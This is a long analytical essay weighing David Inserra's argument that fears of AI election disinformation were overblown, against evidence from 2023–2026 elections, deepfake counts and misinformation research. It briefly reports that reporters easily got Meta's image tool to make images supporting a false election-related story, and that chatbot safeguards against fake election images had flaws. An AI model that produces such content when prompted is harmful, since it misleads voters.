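# David Inserra on whether fears of AI election disinformation were overblown

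## Inserra's argument and the warnings it answers

David Inserra is a fellow for free expression and technology at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, DC. He previously spent four years on the content policy teams of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. He wrote and enforced rules there on hate speech, violent speech and restricted goods, according to his Cato staff page, *David Inserra*. He argues that the long-predicted flood of AI-made fakes has not damaged American elections, and that governments acting on fear of it end up restricting lawful speech.

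The fakes in question come from generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. A deepfake is a realistic image, video or audio recording, made or altered with AI, that depicts something that did not happen, such as a candidate's cloned voice reading words the candidate never spoke. People also make misleading media without AI, by cropping a photograph, slowing a video or misdating real footage, and researchers call these cheap fakes. Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone means to deceive, while disinformation is false information spread to deceive or do harm. A deepfake that its maker posts as disinformation can become misinformation when a fooled viewer passes it on.

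Some of the dispute is about real evidence being dismissed as fake. A politician caught on tape can claim that the tape is AI, and the advantage gained this way is called the liar's dividend. Legislators have mostly targeted actual fakes, through election deepfake laws that ban, or require labels on, certain AI-made or altered media about candidates or elections. Inserra thinks such laws are a product of moral panic, which is public alarm about a supposed threat that is out of proportion to the evidence. He calls it an elite panic when leading institutions are the ones alarmed.

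### The World Economic Forum's ranking

The warning Inserra returns to most comes from the World Economic Forum, the Geneva organisation that hosts the annual Davos meeting of political and business leaders. For its *Global Risks Report 2024*, 1,490 experts from universities, business, government and civil society rated the severity of 34 global risks in the autumn of 2023. They ranked misinformation and disinformation first over the next two years, with an average score of 4.7 on a scale of 1 to 7. Extreme weather came second, and war between states came fifth, at 4.2.

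The Forum tied the result closely to elections. Close to three billion people were due to vote over the following two years, and its analysts wrote that false information could undermine the legitimacy of the newly elected governments and lead to unrest, violence and even terrorism. They put much of the blame on AI models that anyone could now use to clone a voice or build a counterfeit website.

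Inserra cites this ranking in each of his three main texts, always as a ranking of AI-powered misinformation. That is a little stronger than what the experts said. The risk they ranked first covered false information from any source, including state television and rumour. AI appeared by name in a separate question about which risks were most likely to cause a global crisis in 2024. In that question, 53% of respondents picked AI-generated misinformation and disinformation, behind extreme weather at 66%. Inserra's paraphrase is understandable, since the press release for the report, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2024* (2024), also referred to "AI-driven misinformation and disinformation".

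The World Economic Forum defined the top-ranked risk as persistent false information that shifts public opinion "in a significant way towards distrust in facts and authority". Because the definition already includes the effect on opinion, respondents were largely judging how bad such a shift would be, and a high score is little evidence that they thought it likely. The 53% figure is much closer to a forecast, and it is the one that can be checked against the 2024 elections.

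The alarm also varied more by country than the headline suggests. In a companion survey, the Forum asked over 11,000 business leaders which risks most threatened their own countries. Among countries with upcoming elections, misinformation and disinformation ranked first in India, sixth in the United States, eleventh in both the United Kingdom and Mexico, and twenty-second in South Africa.

Experts remained worried about disinformation after the 2024 elections. Elsner, Atkinson and Zahidi (2025) reported in *Global Risks Report 2025* that over 900 experts had again ranked misinformation and disinformation as the top risk over two years. The category fell to second in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), behind geoeconomic confrontation (the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar measures as weapons). Elsner (2026) wrote in *These are the top 10 risks in 2026* that over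 1,300 people were surveyed for that edition and that the category ranked fourth over ten years. The surveys can't settle whether the respondents had learned anything from 2024, though someone who agrees with Inserra will see experts who do not update when a prediction fails. The category includes wars, public health and much else besides elections, and its rank also depends on how respondents rate the other risks.

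### Three texts, 2024 to 2025

David Inserra wrote that fears over AI had "reached the point of a moral panic" in a briefing paper on AI regulation and free expression. The Cato Institute published the paper on 16 July 2024, less than four months before the US presidential election and before most of the evidence was available. Inserra describes generative AI as a cheap tool for people who want to translate, illustrate or argue for their views. He objects to companies that train their models to avoid controversial opinions, and more strongly to governments that would require it. The paper mentions elections only in passing, in a list of harms that a proposed Senate framework was meant to prevent, and does not document the effect of deepfakes on any vote.

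Most of his evidence is in Policy Analysis 999, *The Misleading Panic over Misinformation*, which the Cato Institute published on 26 June 2025. The paper covers misinformation of every kind and treats AI as the latest instance. He begins with how fast the subject grew, citing a count of around 100 academic articles a year on misinformation before 2011 and around 4,000 in 2021 alone. He notes that concern first spiked after the Brexit referendum and the election of Donald Trump in 2016, when many voters had just rejected conventional wisdom.

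Inserra first objects that people don't agree on what "misinformation" means. Some definitions cover only claims that evidence can show to be false, such as that the Earth is flat. Many others include claims that are merely misleading, which Inserra thinks makes the concept unworkable. He lists statements about COVID-19 that people have called, or might call, misinformation, such as that the disease justified long school closures, or that the speaker had a bad reaction to the vaccine and wants to warn others. The first is an opinion and the second a personal experience. Both leave out context, but so does nearly every newspaper column, and people are usually arguing about which context matters. An official with the power to act against misleading speech would therefore have power over ordinary political disagreement.

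Intent is hard to establish too. In 2017 the researchers behind a dashboard called Hamilton 68 said they were tracking over 600 Twitter accounts linked to Russian influence operations. Twitter's staff investigated the accounts and found them neither strongly Russian nor strongly automated.

The vagueness of the term "misinformation" is a good argument against broad campaigns to stamp it out. The argument is weaker for deepfakes, because whether a candidate spoke the words on a recording is a factual question, even if someone still has to decide whether the recording is a joke. Inserra also says that misinformation is rare, and cites an estimate that fake news makes up about 0.15% of the average American's media diet. That can only be true on a narrow definition, since by his own account most human communication would qualify on a broad one. He can call the term vague and still say misinformation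 is rare, but only if he uses the narrow definition when he counts.

Inserra then turns from definitions to effects. Drawing on the researchers Sacha Altay, Manon Berriche and Alberto Acerbi, he identifies three assumptions behind the alarm: that falsehoods are everywhere online, that people readily believe them, and that believing them changes what people do. He rejects all three. He explains the alarm as an elite panic, in which politicians, journalists and academics are reacting to a technology that lets ordinary people speak without the elite's permission.

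The polls Inserra cites fit awkwardly with the word "elite". In one, about 80% of Americans called the spread of false information a major problem. In another, from 2023, 55% wanted the federal government to restrict false information online even if that limited freedom of information. Inserra accepts that these people are sincere but thinks they have absorbed an exaggerated story from the institutions that tell it. He may be right, but we would expect the same poll results if people were reporting their own experience, and the polls can't be used to determine which explanation is correct.

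The third text, Inserra's testimony to a committee of the Arizona House of Representatives on 14 November 2025, is the first to make deepfakes and elections its main subject. Inserra said that he had first heard serious discussion of deepfakes in 2018, and that before every election since then somebody had warned that this would be the one where they overwhelmed voters. "But, these concerns have not materialized," he told the legislators. In his view, the nearest thing to an exception was a robocall that used a clone of President Biden's voice before the 2024 New Hampshire primary. He also argued that people adapt. They learned to live with Photoshop and to ignore emails from Nigerian princes, and he expects them to learn the habits that AI-made content requires.

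His position has not changed since. Inserra (2026), in *NO FAKES, Real Censorship*, criticized a Senate bill that would give every person a property right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. He repeated that existing laws already cover the harms of deepfakes, and linked to all three earlier texts in support. The post is about the bill's effect on speech and contains no new evidence about elections.

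### The argument step by step

Put together from the three texts, the case runs like this:

1. Before every US election since 2018, policymakers and commentators have warned that deepfakes would overwhelm voters.
2. The harm has not materialised. No deepfake has significantly damaged an American election.
3. Misinformation in general is rarer than people believe, and does less to change minds and behaviour.
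4. The alarm follows an old pattern, in which established institutions fear any technology that lets more people speak.
5. Broad rules against AI-made political content would therefore cost a great deal of lawful speech and prevent little harm.

The historical pattern is the weakest support for Inserra's conclusion about rules. It might explain why people are alarmed, but alarm that fits an old pattern can still be justified. The conclusion therefore needs support from the election record and the research on misinformation.

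The elections of 2018, 2020 and 2022 were weak tests of warnings about AI disinformation, because most people did not yet have tools for making convincing fake voices or videos. Making them used to take specialist skill, and the World Economic Forum based its 2024 warning on the fact that it no longer did. Although the predictions seem to have failed repeatedly since 2018, nearly all the useful evidence comes from 2024 and after.

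Inserra gives much of the credit for avoiding the feared harm to officials, who quickly identified the New Hampshire call as fake and put out correct information about voting. This supports his claim that existing institutions can cope. It is weaker evidence that the danger was overblown, because officials who respond quickly may do so partly because people have spent years warning them. His testimony doesn't distinguish between a threat that someone contained and one that never existed.

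Much of the general research Inserra cites concerns older material, such as fake news sites and the posts that Russian operatives put on Facebook and Twitter in 2016. If people mostly ignore or distrust such material, they may treat deepfakes the same way. But they may not, because a recording of a familiar voice is a different kind of evidence from a headline on an unfamiliar website.

Finally, much depends on the word "broad". Someone could accept every factual claim in the list and still favour a narrow law, such as one against faking an election official's voice to send voters to the wrong place, and Inserra would probably not object.

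### What he concedes

Inserra concedes more of the danger than his titles suggest. He told the Arizona committee that fooling people into staying home, or into voting on faulty information, "is injurious to our democratic system". He wants prosecutors to use the existing laws against fraud and harassment, and he gives the example of a criminal who impersonates an election official to keep people from voting. If legislators doubt that their state's laws cover AI, he thinks it is reasonable for them to clarify that they do.

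Inserra writes in the 2025 Cato Institute paper that the US government has a legitimate interest in countering deliberate lies by foreign states, especially around elections. He mentions the two employees of the Russian broadcaster RT whom prosecutors charged in 2024 with channelling almost $10 million into right-wing American media, and the Iranian operatives charged with hacking the Trump campaign. But he objects that officials hunting for foreign propaganda often start treating Americans who hold similar views as part of the operation. He thinks the foreign efforts have had little effect on voters, and concludes that the response has done more harm than the interference itself.

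Given these concessions, Inserra is closer to the World Economic Forum than he lets on. In its 2024 report, the Forum also warned that governments might use the fight against false information to decide what is true and to silence journalists and opponents. But its analysts saw a danger in doing too little as well, and Inserra disagrees with them on that.

Inserra says very little about elections outside the United States. His Arizona testimony discusses none, as one would expect before a state committee. The two Cato papers mention other jurisdictions, especially the European Union, mainly as examples of bad regulation. But the Forum's warning covered Bangladesh, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Pakistan and the United Kingdom as well as the United States. A quiet election in one country with strong courts and a large press corps is weak evidence about the other six.

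## What happened in elections from 2023 to 2026

### The New Hampshire robocall

Inserra treats a robocall imitating President Biden as the nearest miss. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of the state's Democrats received a recorded message in what sounded like Biden's voice. It used his catchphrase about "malarkey" and told them to "save your vote for the November election" (Ramer, Associated Press, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). Prosecutors said the message implied that people who voted in the primary could not vote in November, which was untrue. *The AI Election Panic* (Calvet-Bademunt, 2025) puts the number of recipients at up to 20,000.

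Steven Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, admitted arranging the call. He paid a street magician $150 for the recording, which the magician said took 20 minutes and cost $1 to make, as Tuquero (2024) reported in *‘Not the AI election’*, a review for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Kramer also faked the caller ID so that the calls seemed to come from a prominent local Democrat who was not involved.

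Officials did more than issue the quick correction that Inserra praises. Less than three weeks after the call, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone and broadcast companies, banned AI-generated voices in robocalls. In August 2024 Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million, and in September the FCC fined Kramer $6 million. New Hampshire prosecutors charged him with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate.

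Kramer told the jury that he had meant the call as a warning. He said he kept hearing from people who used AI in campaigns and was worried by the lack of rules, so he made a New Year's resolution to do something, thinking, "This is going to be my one good deed this year." His account is open to some doubt because he had worked for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the nomination. The Phillips campaign denied any part in the scheme, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Inserra takes Kramer's explanation as a sign that false AI content isn't always malicious. He may be right, but a voter who stayed home because of the call lost a vote regardless of Kramer's intent.

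In June 2025 the jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 counts. This is awkward for Inserra, who told the Arizona legislators that "existing systems and laws largely worked" to prevent significant harm. He attributes the acquittal to peculiarities of the 2024 primary, which was unusual. The Democratic National Committee had moved New Hampshire out of its early slot, Biden didn't put his name on the ballot (he won anyway, as a write-in), and Kramer's lawyers argued that the state's voter suppression law did not cover an unsanctioned straw poll. But the defence also argued that Kramer had impersonated nobody, because the message never gave Biden's name and Biden was not a declared candidate. Anyone who clones a famous voice without naming the speaker could make the same argument about the name. Juries don't explain their verdicts, so nobody can say which argument persuaded this one.

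The fine is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kramer told the Associated Press after the verdict that he would not pay it, and the FCC had imposed it for faking caller ID, which a deepfake on social media does not involve. The agency did have a settled test for who is responsible for a call. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, it asks whether a person was "so involved in placing the call as to be deemed to have initiated it", and it found that Kramer was, although he had not physically placed the calls. The case was the agency's third action against political robocalls since the previous presidential election.

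The correction seems to have worked, but the punishment mostly did not. The most effective existing penalty fell on the phone company, which now has a reason to check whose calls it carries. Inserra's claim that the call did no significant harm is plausible, given Biden's win, but no one knows how many people it kept at home, and the result of a lopsided primary can't show that.

### Counting the fakes of 2024

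One robocall is little evidence either way, and several groups have tried to count cases of AI use in elections. The best-known analysis is *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, written by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of known AI uses in elections around the world in 2024. They asked whether each case involved an intent to deceive, and for each deceptive one they estimated the cost of making something similar without AI.

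In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. The largest group was campaign material, and in 19 of 22 such cases the apparent aim was to improve it, for example by translating a speech. A Californian candidate with laryngitis used a clone of his own voice to read his typed remarks to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that making similar content without AI would cost no more than a few hundred dollars, enough to hire a voice actor or someone good at Photoshop. One of the supposed deepfakes was actually a video of a hired stage actor.

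The half-and-half split depends on how the cases were sorted. A chatbot that gives a voter a wrong answer about an election counts as non-deceptive because nobody intended the error, even though the voter is just as misinformed. Four of the deceptive cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces. Excluding them raises the non-deceptive share to 39 of 74.

The cost estimates matter more to Inserra's case. If a few hundred dollars buys the same fake without AI, then AI has removed only a small obstacle, and the fear of a flood of fakes looks misplaced. Kapoor and Narayanan add that the hard part of an influence campaign is distribution, which AI does not make cheaper. They apply this to the robocall, which a human impersonator could have recorded. They also doubt that many people believed the president was personally phoning to ask them not to vote. That doubt seems hasty, because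 campaigns often send recorded messages and a listener only had to believe that Biden had recorded one.

The argument from price is also incomplete, because a few hundred dollars per fake is trivial for one video but a real expense for a thousand, each tailored to a different town. The 2024 cases could hardly show this difference, since most were single items that became famous.

The Taylor Swift images show how little AI sometimes adds. Donald Trump shared pictures on Truth Social implying that Swift had endorsed him and that her fans were moving to support him. Some showed AI-generated women in "Swifties for Trump" shirts, and at least one of these carried a "satire" label. Two were real photographs of a real Trump supporter. Swift publicly corrected the record. As Kapoor and Narayanan point out, anyone could have pasted an endorsement onto an existing photograph of her or handed out free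 shirts at a rally.

Cheap fakes were more common than AI-generated content. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the News Literacy Project, an American nonprofit, which catalogued known misinformation about the 2024 US election and found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content. They report a ratio of more than 20 to one in Bangladesh, and they cite an Indian fact-checker who saw roughly ten times as many cheap fakes and conventional edits as deepfakes. In one Indian example, someone cut the word "not" from a speech so that the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi seemed to predict his rival's victory. Foreign operations also spread falsehoods without AI. A Russian network that analysts call Storm-1516 spread a video in which a woman falsely accused Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run, and according to Tuquero, the video was not AI-generated.

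All these ratios count items that fact-checkers noticed, and a good deepfake is harder to notice than a badly cropped photograph. They also don't measure how many people saw each item. Meta reported an even lower figure, with AI content on elections, politics and social topics making up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around the 2024 elections. Meta has an interest in reporting a low number, but the other counts also found a low share.

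Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found no significant evidence that AI had altered the outcome of elections in the United Kingdom, France, the European Union or the United States, according to Calvet-Bademunt's summary of their work. This is good evidence against the direst warnings, but a fake can do harm without changing an outcome. Few people would call a fake harmless if it moved 10,000 votes in a race decided by 200,000.

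### What the counts miss

Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections*, describe an archive of AI in political communication that their centres at New York University set up with the main trade association of American political consultants. They hoped to get material directly from the people making it, but hardly any consultants sent anything, perhaps because voters dislike AI and consultants did not want to admit using it. The lack of data complicates any claim that the fears were overblown.

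Research assistants then searched the political ads in Meta's and Google's public libraries by hand for a small grey label reading "digitally created", because neither company included the label in its downloadable data. They found 71 examples. Most comparable databases held fewer than 100, and the largest, at Purdue University, held just under 500 going back to 2017. Brennen and colleagues think even Purdue's total is far below the true number.

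They criticize the optimists and the alarmists equally. They write that the worst predictions failed, but that it is also rash to declare that "political misinformation is not an AI problem", the subtitle of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay. Kapoor and Narayanan partly concede this, saying the small number of known deepfakes could mean either that the problem is small or that the database is missing many entries.

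The missing entries are unlikely to be a random sample. Journalists found the Biden call because it imitated a president and reached thousands of phones. A cloned voice in a county commissioner's race might reach 300 people, and with no local newspaper to check it, nobody would add it to a list. Researchers have suggested that AI could matter more in such races, which is why the New York team set out to cover them. Calvet-Bademunt, who thinks the fears of 2024 were "significantly overblown", also warns that the finding may not hold for local elections or other countries.

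People worried about AI election disinformation usually cite Slovakia. Shortly before the 2023 parliamentary election, a deepfake audio clip spread in which Michal Šimečka, an opposition leader, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Fact-checkers quickly debunked it, but Šimečka's party lost, and commentators wondered whether a fake had decided a national election for the first time. Nobody has shown that it did. Calvet-Bademunt argues that alarming accounts leave out widespread distrust of institutions, sympathy for Russia among part of the public, and politicians who were spreading disinformation themselves. These factors could explain the loss without the clip, but they could also explain why people were ready to believe it, so they don't rule out an effect. The clip remains the best candidate for a deepfake that affected an election, though the evidence that it did is weak.

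AI was also used in 2024 for propaganda that may well work without fooling people about facts. In Indonesia, the Golkar party released a video in which the dictator Suharto endorsed its candidates. Suharto died in 2008, so no viewer could have thought he had recorded it. Soon afterwards his son-in-law, Prabowo Subianto, whom Golkar supported, won the presidency. Prabowo's campaign also used AI-made cartoons to soften his image as a former general accused of human rights abuses. Michigan Public (2024) carried another complaint, that there had been "a general polluting of the information ecosystem" in which people "just started to give up", an effect that no list of incidents would capture.

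Hany Farid, a specialist in detecting manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, thought AI misinformation would affect the 2024 vote, but to an unknown degree. This is compatible with Inserra's claim that there was no significant harm, since the record doesn't rule out a small effect. Farid's claim is also very hard to refute, because it could be true even of an election with no visible disruption. The evidence does count against the people who predicted an effect too large to miss.

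### Did the precautions work?

The warnings themselves could also explain the quiet outcome. Daniel Schiff, a Purdue political scientist who helps run the database there, told Tuquero that the attention from advocates, officials and researchers "did matter" and credited detection tools, public-awareness campaigns and outright bans. Sixteen states had passed laws on AI in campaigns. OpenAI and Meta said their tools had rejected hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the leading candidates.

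Calvet-Bademunt replies that the laws can't have made the difference, because AI also had little effect in the EU, where the AI Act was not yet in force, and in the many American states that had no relevant rules. This is a fair point, and it helps Inserra, who objects mainly to legislation. But the other items on Schiff's list could still have mattered, since a chatbot's refusal to draw Joe Biden also applies in states without such laws.

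The refusals are hard to interpret, though, because nobody knows how many of those requests came from people with bad intentions and how many from people who wanted a funny picture. The safeguards also didn't always work, and PolitiFact's reporters easily got Meta's tool to make images that supported the false story about Haitian immigrants eating pets in Springfield, Ohio. A determined liar who met a refusal also had other options, since the cheap fakes of 2024 did well without AI.

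A third, less discussed explanation is that campaigns were afraid of the technology. *The year of the AI election that wasn't* (The Star, August 2024) drew on interviews with 23 technology companies and seven campaigns, and found that few candidates were buying AI tools. Their internal polls showed that AI made voters nervous. Three of the companies said campaigns would buy only if the public never found out. On this account, 2024 was quiet partly because campaigns thought using AI would hurt them politically, and later elections would stay quiet only as long as campaigns believed that.

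### The 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks American political advertising, estimated that campaigns spent about $50,000 on AI-made ads in the 2024 elections. Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*, reported that the group's figure for the midterms was over $137 million by October 2026. After the vote on 3 November, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, cited a total of $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads.

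The multiple exaggerates the growth because the 2024 figure, $50,000, is so small. That figure is almost certainly too low, since some campaigns would use AI only in secret. The 2026 figure is an undercount as well. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), published in September, counted 164 AI ads, up from 33 in May, which researchers had found through news reports, disclaimers and their own monitoring. Of the 164, 69% carried no disclaimer about AI. Michael Franz, a co-director, had explained in the project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that his team could catch obvious deepfakes, such as Barack Obama patting a candidate for governor of Maine on the back while the candidate holds a pile of cash, but missed subtler uses.

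James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, became the most prominent target. The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released an AI-generated video of him. Within days, a group called Citizens for Sanity posted six more pieces of AI-generated content. In one, a lifelike Talarico says "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist" while a woman hurries three children past him. PolitiFact reported that the events in the group's ads never took place.

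Unlike the fakes that most of the warnings described, these ads came from political groups that bought airtime or posted under their own names, so Talarico could see the attacks and answer them. In one ad, he walked among television sets playing the attacks and denied the claims one by one. Another included the line "Made by humans, not AI". Inserra could reasonably call this ordinary campaigning with a new tool, since attack ads have always caricatured. But a caricature is harder to recognise when it looks like news footage, and most of the spending that Wesleyan tracked went on ads with no label. Walker (2026) reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that some experts also worry that voters who see enough of this material will begin to doubt real footage.

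It is unclear whether the ads won votes. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* offers a guess, based on one mayoral campaign, that they mostly excite online influencers who already support the candidate. That can bring in followers and donations from across the country, which are not much use in a city election.

Some incidents were closer to the original fear. Los Angeles County's registrar reported altered footage of ballot counting, which threatens confidence in the count more than it hurts any candidate. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Larry Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, says that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of misinformation, and that AI-supported conspiracy theories account for part of it. If frightened officials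 resign, that harms elections in a way that election results would not show.

Foreign governments also used AI in influence campaigns. In October 2026 the news site The Record, in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, described two campaigns whose accounts OpenAI had banned. The Russian operators ran a sham research centre in Latin America, staffed by locals who apparently didn't know whom they worked for, and used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. Some of their claims spread widely enough that officials had to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. A researcher quoted by Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, said editors ran the articles because they read as authentic. The same operation's AI-written social media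 comments drew little notice. AI made the forgeries easier, but the operators still needed real outlets to carry them, which fits what Kapoor and Narayanan say about distribution. Neither campaign is known to have changed how Americans voted.

The 2026 elections are a better test than those of 2024 because AI use rose while some of the precautions got weaker. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center tested popular chatbots between February and August. The chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, including those they had made themselves. Follow-up tests in October found that the safeguards against making fake election images still had serious flaws. In *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, DiMolfetta (2026) cited sources who said the federal government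 was cooperating less with states and technology companies before the vote. The figures that Deck reported after the election measure spending, not how voters responded. If studies of turnout and vote choice find nothing unusual in 2026, the idea that precautions saved the 2024 elections will be much less convincing.

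## Research on whether false content changes beliefs and votes

Election records show that no disaster happened, but not why. Inserra bases his explanation on misinformation research. In his 2025 Cato Institute paper, he argues that people see little false content, believe less of it than surveys suggest, and rarely act on it. If he is right, better fakes won't change much, though much of his evidence predates them.

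### How much false content people see

Inserra's main figure is that fake news makes up 0.15% of the average American's media diet. For someone who spends eight hours a day on television and the internet, that is about 43 seconds. Most of that time goes to entertainment and other non-news content, so fake news must be a larger share of the news people see, though Inserra doesn't say how much larger.

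He adds that a small group of users see most false content, and that they were already inclined to believe it. For elections this is mostly reassuring, because committed partisans have usually already decided how to vote. It is less reassuring about violence, which can take only one believer. Inserra himself mentions the armed man who went to a Washington pizza restaurant because he believed online rumours of child trafficking there.

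Inserra also disputes the popular idea that false stories spread faster than true ones online. He says the influential paper behind it compared only contested stories that fact-checkers had rated true or false. When the researchers looked at a wider range of news, they found that true stories regularly go viral too.

He complains, fairly, that researchers concentrate on social media because the data are convenient, when tabloids and broadcasters spread falsehoods too. But this weakens his own number, since an estimate of "fake news" may well leave out a false claim in an ordinary newspaper. An average over months is also little help in judging a single deepfake, because a fake that half the country watched for 30 seconds on the eve of an election would hardly change the average.

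### Whether people believe it

Inserra cites a review of 180 surveys about misinformation, over 90% of which had no clear "I don't know" or "Not sure" option. People who had never thought about a claim had to guess, and the surveys recorded some of those guesses as false beliefs. Published figures for how many Americans believe some falsehood are therefore probably too high, though the review contains no corrected figures to show by how much. Weak beliefs can also matter in an election, since a voter who half believed the New Hampshire robocall might have stayed home to be safe.

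*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), a long review of research on generative AI and elections, has better evidence on gullibility. It cites a meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay that pooled the results of earlier studies, covering more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. On average, people were good at telling true news from false, and they erred more by doubting true stories than by accepting false ones. Sacha Altay also co-wrote the paper that Inserra takes as his starting point, so the review and that paper aren't independent.

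This supports Inserra, although judging a news story is a different task from recognising a cloned voice. Simon and Altay reply that the source matters more than realism even for video, and that a poor-quality phone clip shared by the BBC will have far more impact than a polished one from a stranger. That seems right when viewers know where a clip came from, but forgers can fake the source too, as Steven Kramer did with his caller ID.

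### Russia in 2016

Inserra's main example of false content that failed to change behaviour is the Russian campaign of 2016. Facebook estimated that Russian posts or ads might have reached 126 million people, and the estimate for Twitter was 32 million users. Yet researchers who studied the Twitter operation found that the posts mostly reached a small, heavily Republican group, and found "no evidence" that exposure changed attitudes, polarization or voting behaviour.

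This finding is a good reason to distrust large figures for reach. It is narrower than Inserra's conclusion that the Russian efforts had minimal impact, because the study covers Twitter but not the larger Facebook audience or the hacking of Trump's opponents. The study found no evidence of an effect, but there may have been one too small for it to detect.

Inserra then notes that Russia spent around $150,000 on Facebook before the election, roughly 0.2% of the approximately $81 million that the Clinton and Trump campaigns spent on Facebook ads. He calls the Russian spending "a mere drop in the bucket".

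Spending is a weak guide to influence because what a message cost is only loosely related to how many people saw it, and hardly at all to whether it convinced them. If Facebook's figure of 126 million people is right, Russia paid about a tenth of a cent per person, presumably because users shared many of the posts for free. The two campaigns were also spending against each other, so some of their $81 million cancelled out. Generative AI makes the comparison even less reliable, since a propagandist can now make far more material for the same money.

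Inserra also quotes researchers who say that assessing how misinformation affects behaviour is "a daunting task". He concludes that nobody has shown misinformation to cause widespread harm, though by the same reasoning nobody has shown that the harm is small.

### Why mass persuasion is hard

Simon and Altay fill part of this gap with research on political advertising, whose effects scholars have measured much better. Kalla and Broockman pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and ads in American general elections and estimated that the average effect on candidate choice was zero. They also found an average effect of zero in nine experiments of their own. Aggarwal and colleagues studied about two million persuadable voters, showed those in the treatment group an average of 754 ads over eight months, and found small effects on turnout. Allcott and colleagues removed political ads from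 people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no detectable effect on knowledge, turnout or opinions of the candidates.

If professionals with billions of dollars can barely sway voters, an anonymous person spreading AI-generated fakes seems unlikely to do better. A fake might have an advantage because it can offer shocking new "evidence", which a normal ad seldom does, but people also discount shocking evidence from strangers.

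Simon and Altay's second reason is that attention is scarce. AI can produce a million false posts, but voters don't have any more time to read them, and each post competes with entertainment and other political content. They acknowledge that AI content could matter more where little other information circulates, which would include small local races that nobody monitors.

Their third reason is that demand limits misinformation more than supply does. People who dislike vaccines go looking for vaccine-sceptical websites, and there are already plenty online. More falsehoods would have an effect only if some demand were unmet. This also explains why cheap fakes do so well, since people who want to believe something don't need it to be well produced.

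I think the demand argument is the strongest of the three when applied to websites and the weakest when applied to paid ads and phone calls. Voters in New Hampshire did not seek out the fake message from Joe Biden, and a campaign that buys airtime for an AI-made video is paying to reach people who never asked for it.

### A small effect in a close race

An effect can be large enough to decide a close election but too small for a study to detect. Suppose a million people vote and candidate A is ahead by 1,000 votes until a deepfake persuades 600 of A's supporters, or 0.06% of voters, to switch to B, who then wins by 200. Even if only a tenth of voters saw the fake, it changed the votes of just 0.6% of those who saw it. A study comparing 5,000 people who saw it with 5,000 who didn't would have a margin of error of about two percentage points, so it would probably miss the effect.

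Null results from ordinary-sized studies therefore can't rule out a decisive fake. Aggarwal and colleagues needed a vast sample to detect the small effects they found. The example shows that a deepfake could decide a very close election, but it isn't a reason to expect one to do so. Nor is it a reason to worry about AI more than about anything else that could move 600 votes, such as rain on election day or a candidate's bad joke.

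### Chatbots that argue

The best evidence that AI can change political opinions comes from two studies published in December 2025, neither of which used deepfakes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant rated a political statement on a 100-point scale, chatted for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models that argued for one side, and then rated the statement again.

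People in the average condition moved 9.4 points further towards the model's position than a control group did. The researchers estimated that a system built for maximum persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original shift.

The other study, by Lin and colleagues in *Nature*, dealt with real candidates. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that over 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for that candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the gain remained a month later. In Massachusetts, conversations about a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs produced shifts of over 10 points, perhaps because voters had firmer views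 about Trump than about psychedelics.

Vargiu and Nai compare these results with the effect of political advertising, which they say shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison is suggestive but rough, because someone whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 23 on a 100-point scale is still going to vote for Trump.

The experimental setting also seems to explain much of the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some participants a 200-word message written by AI instead of a chat. The chat was 41% to 52% more persuasive, which implies that the written message alone moved people by about 7 points. Ordinary campaign leaflets have a much smaller effect. People paid to read an argument, on an issue they may never have considered, are easier to persuade than voters at home with their phones.

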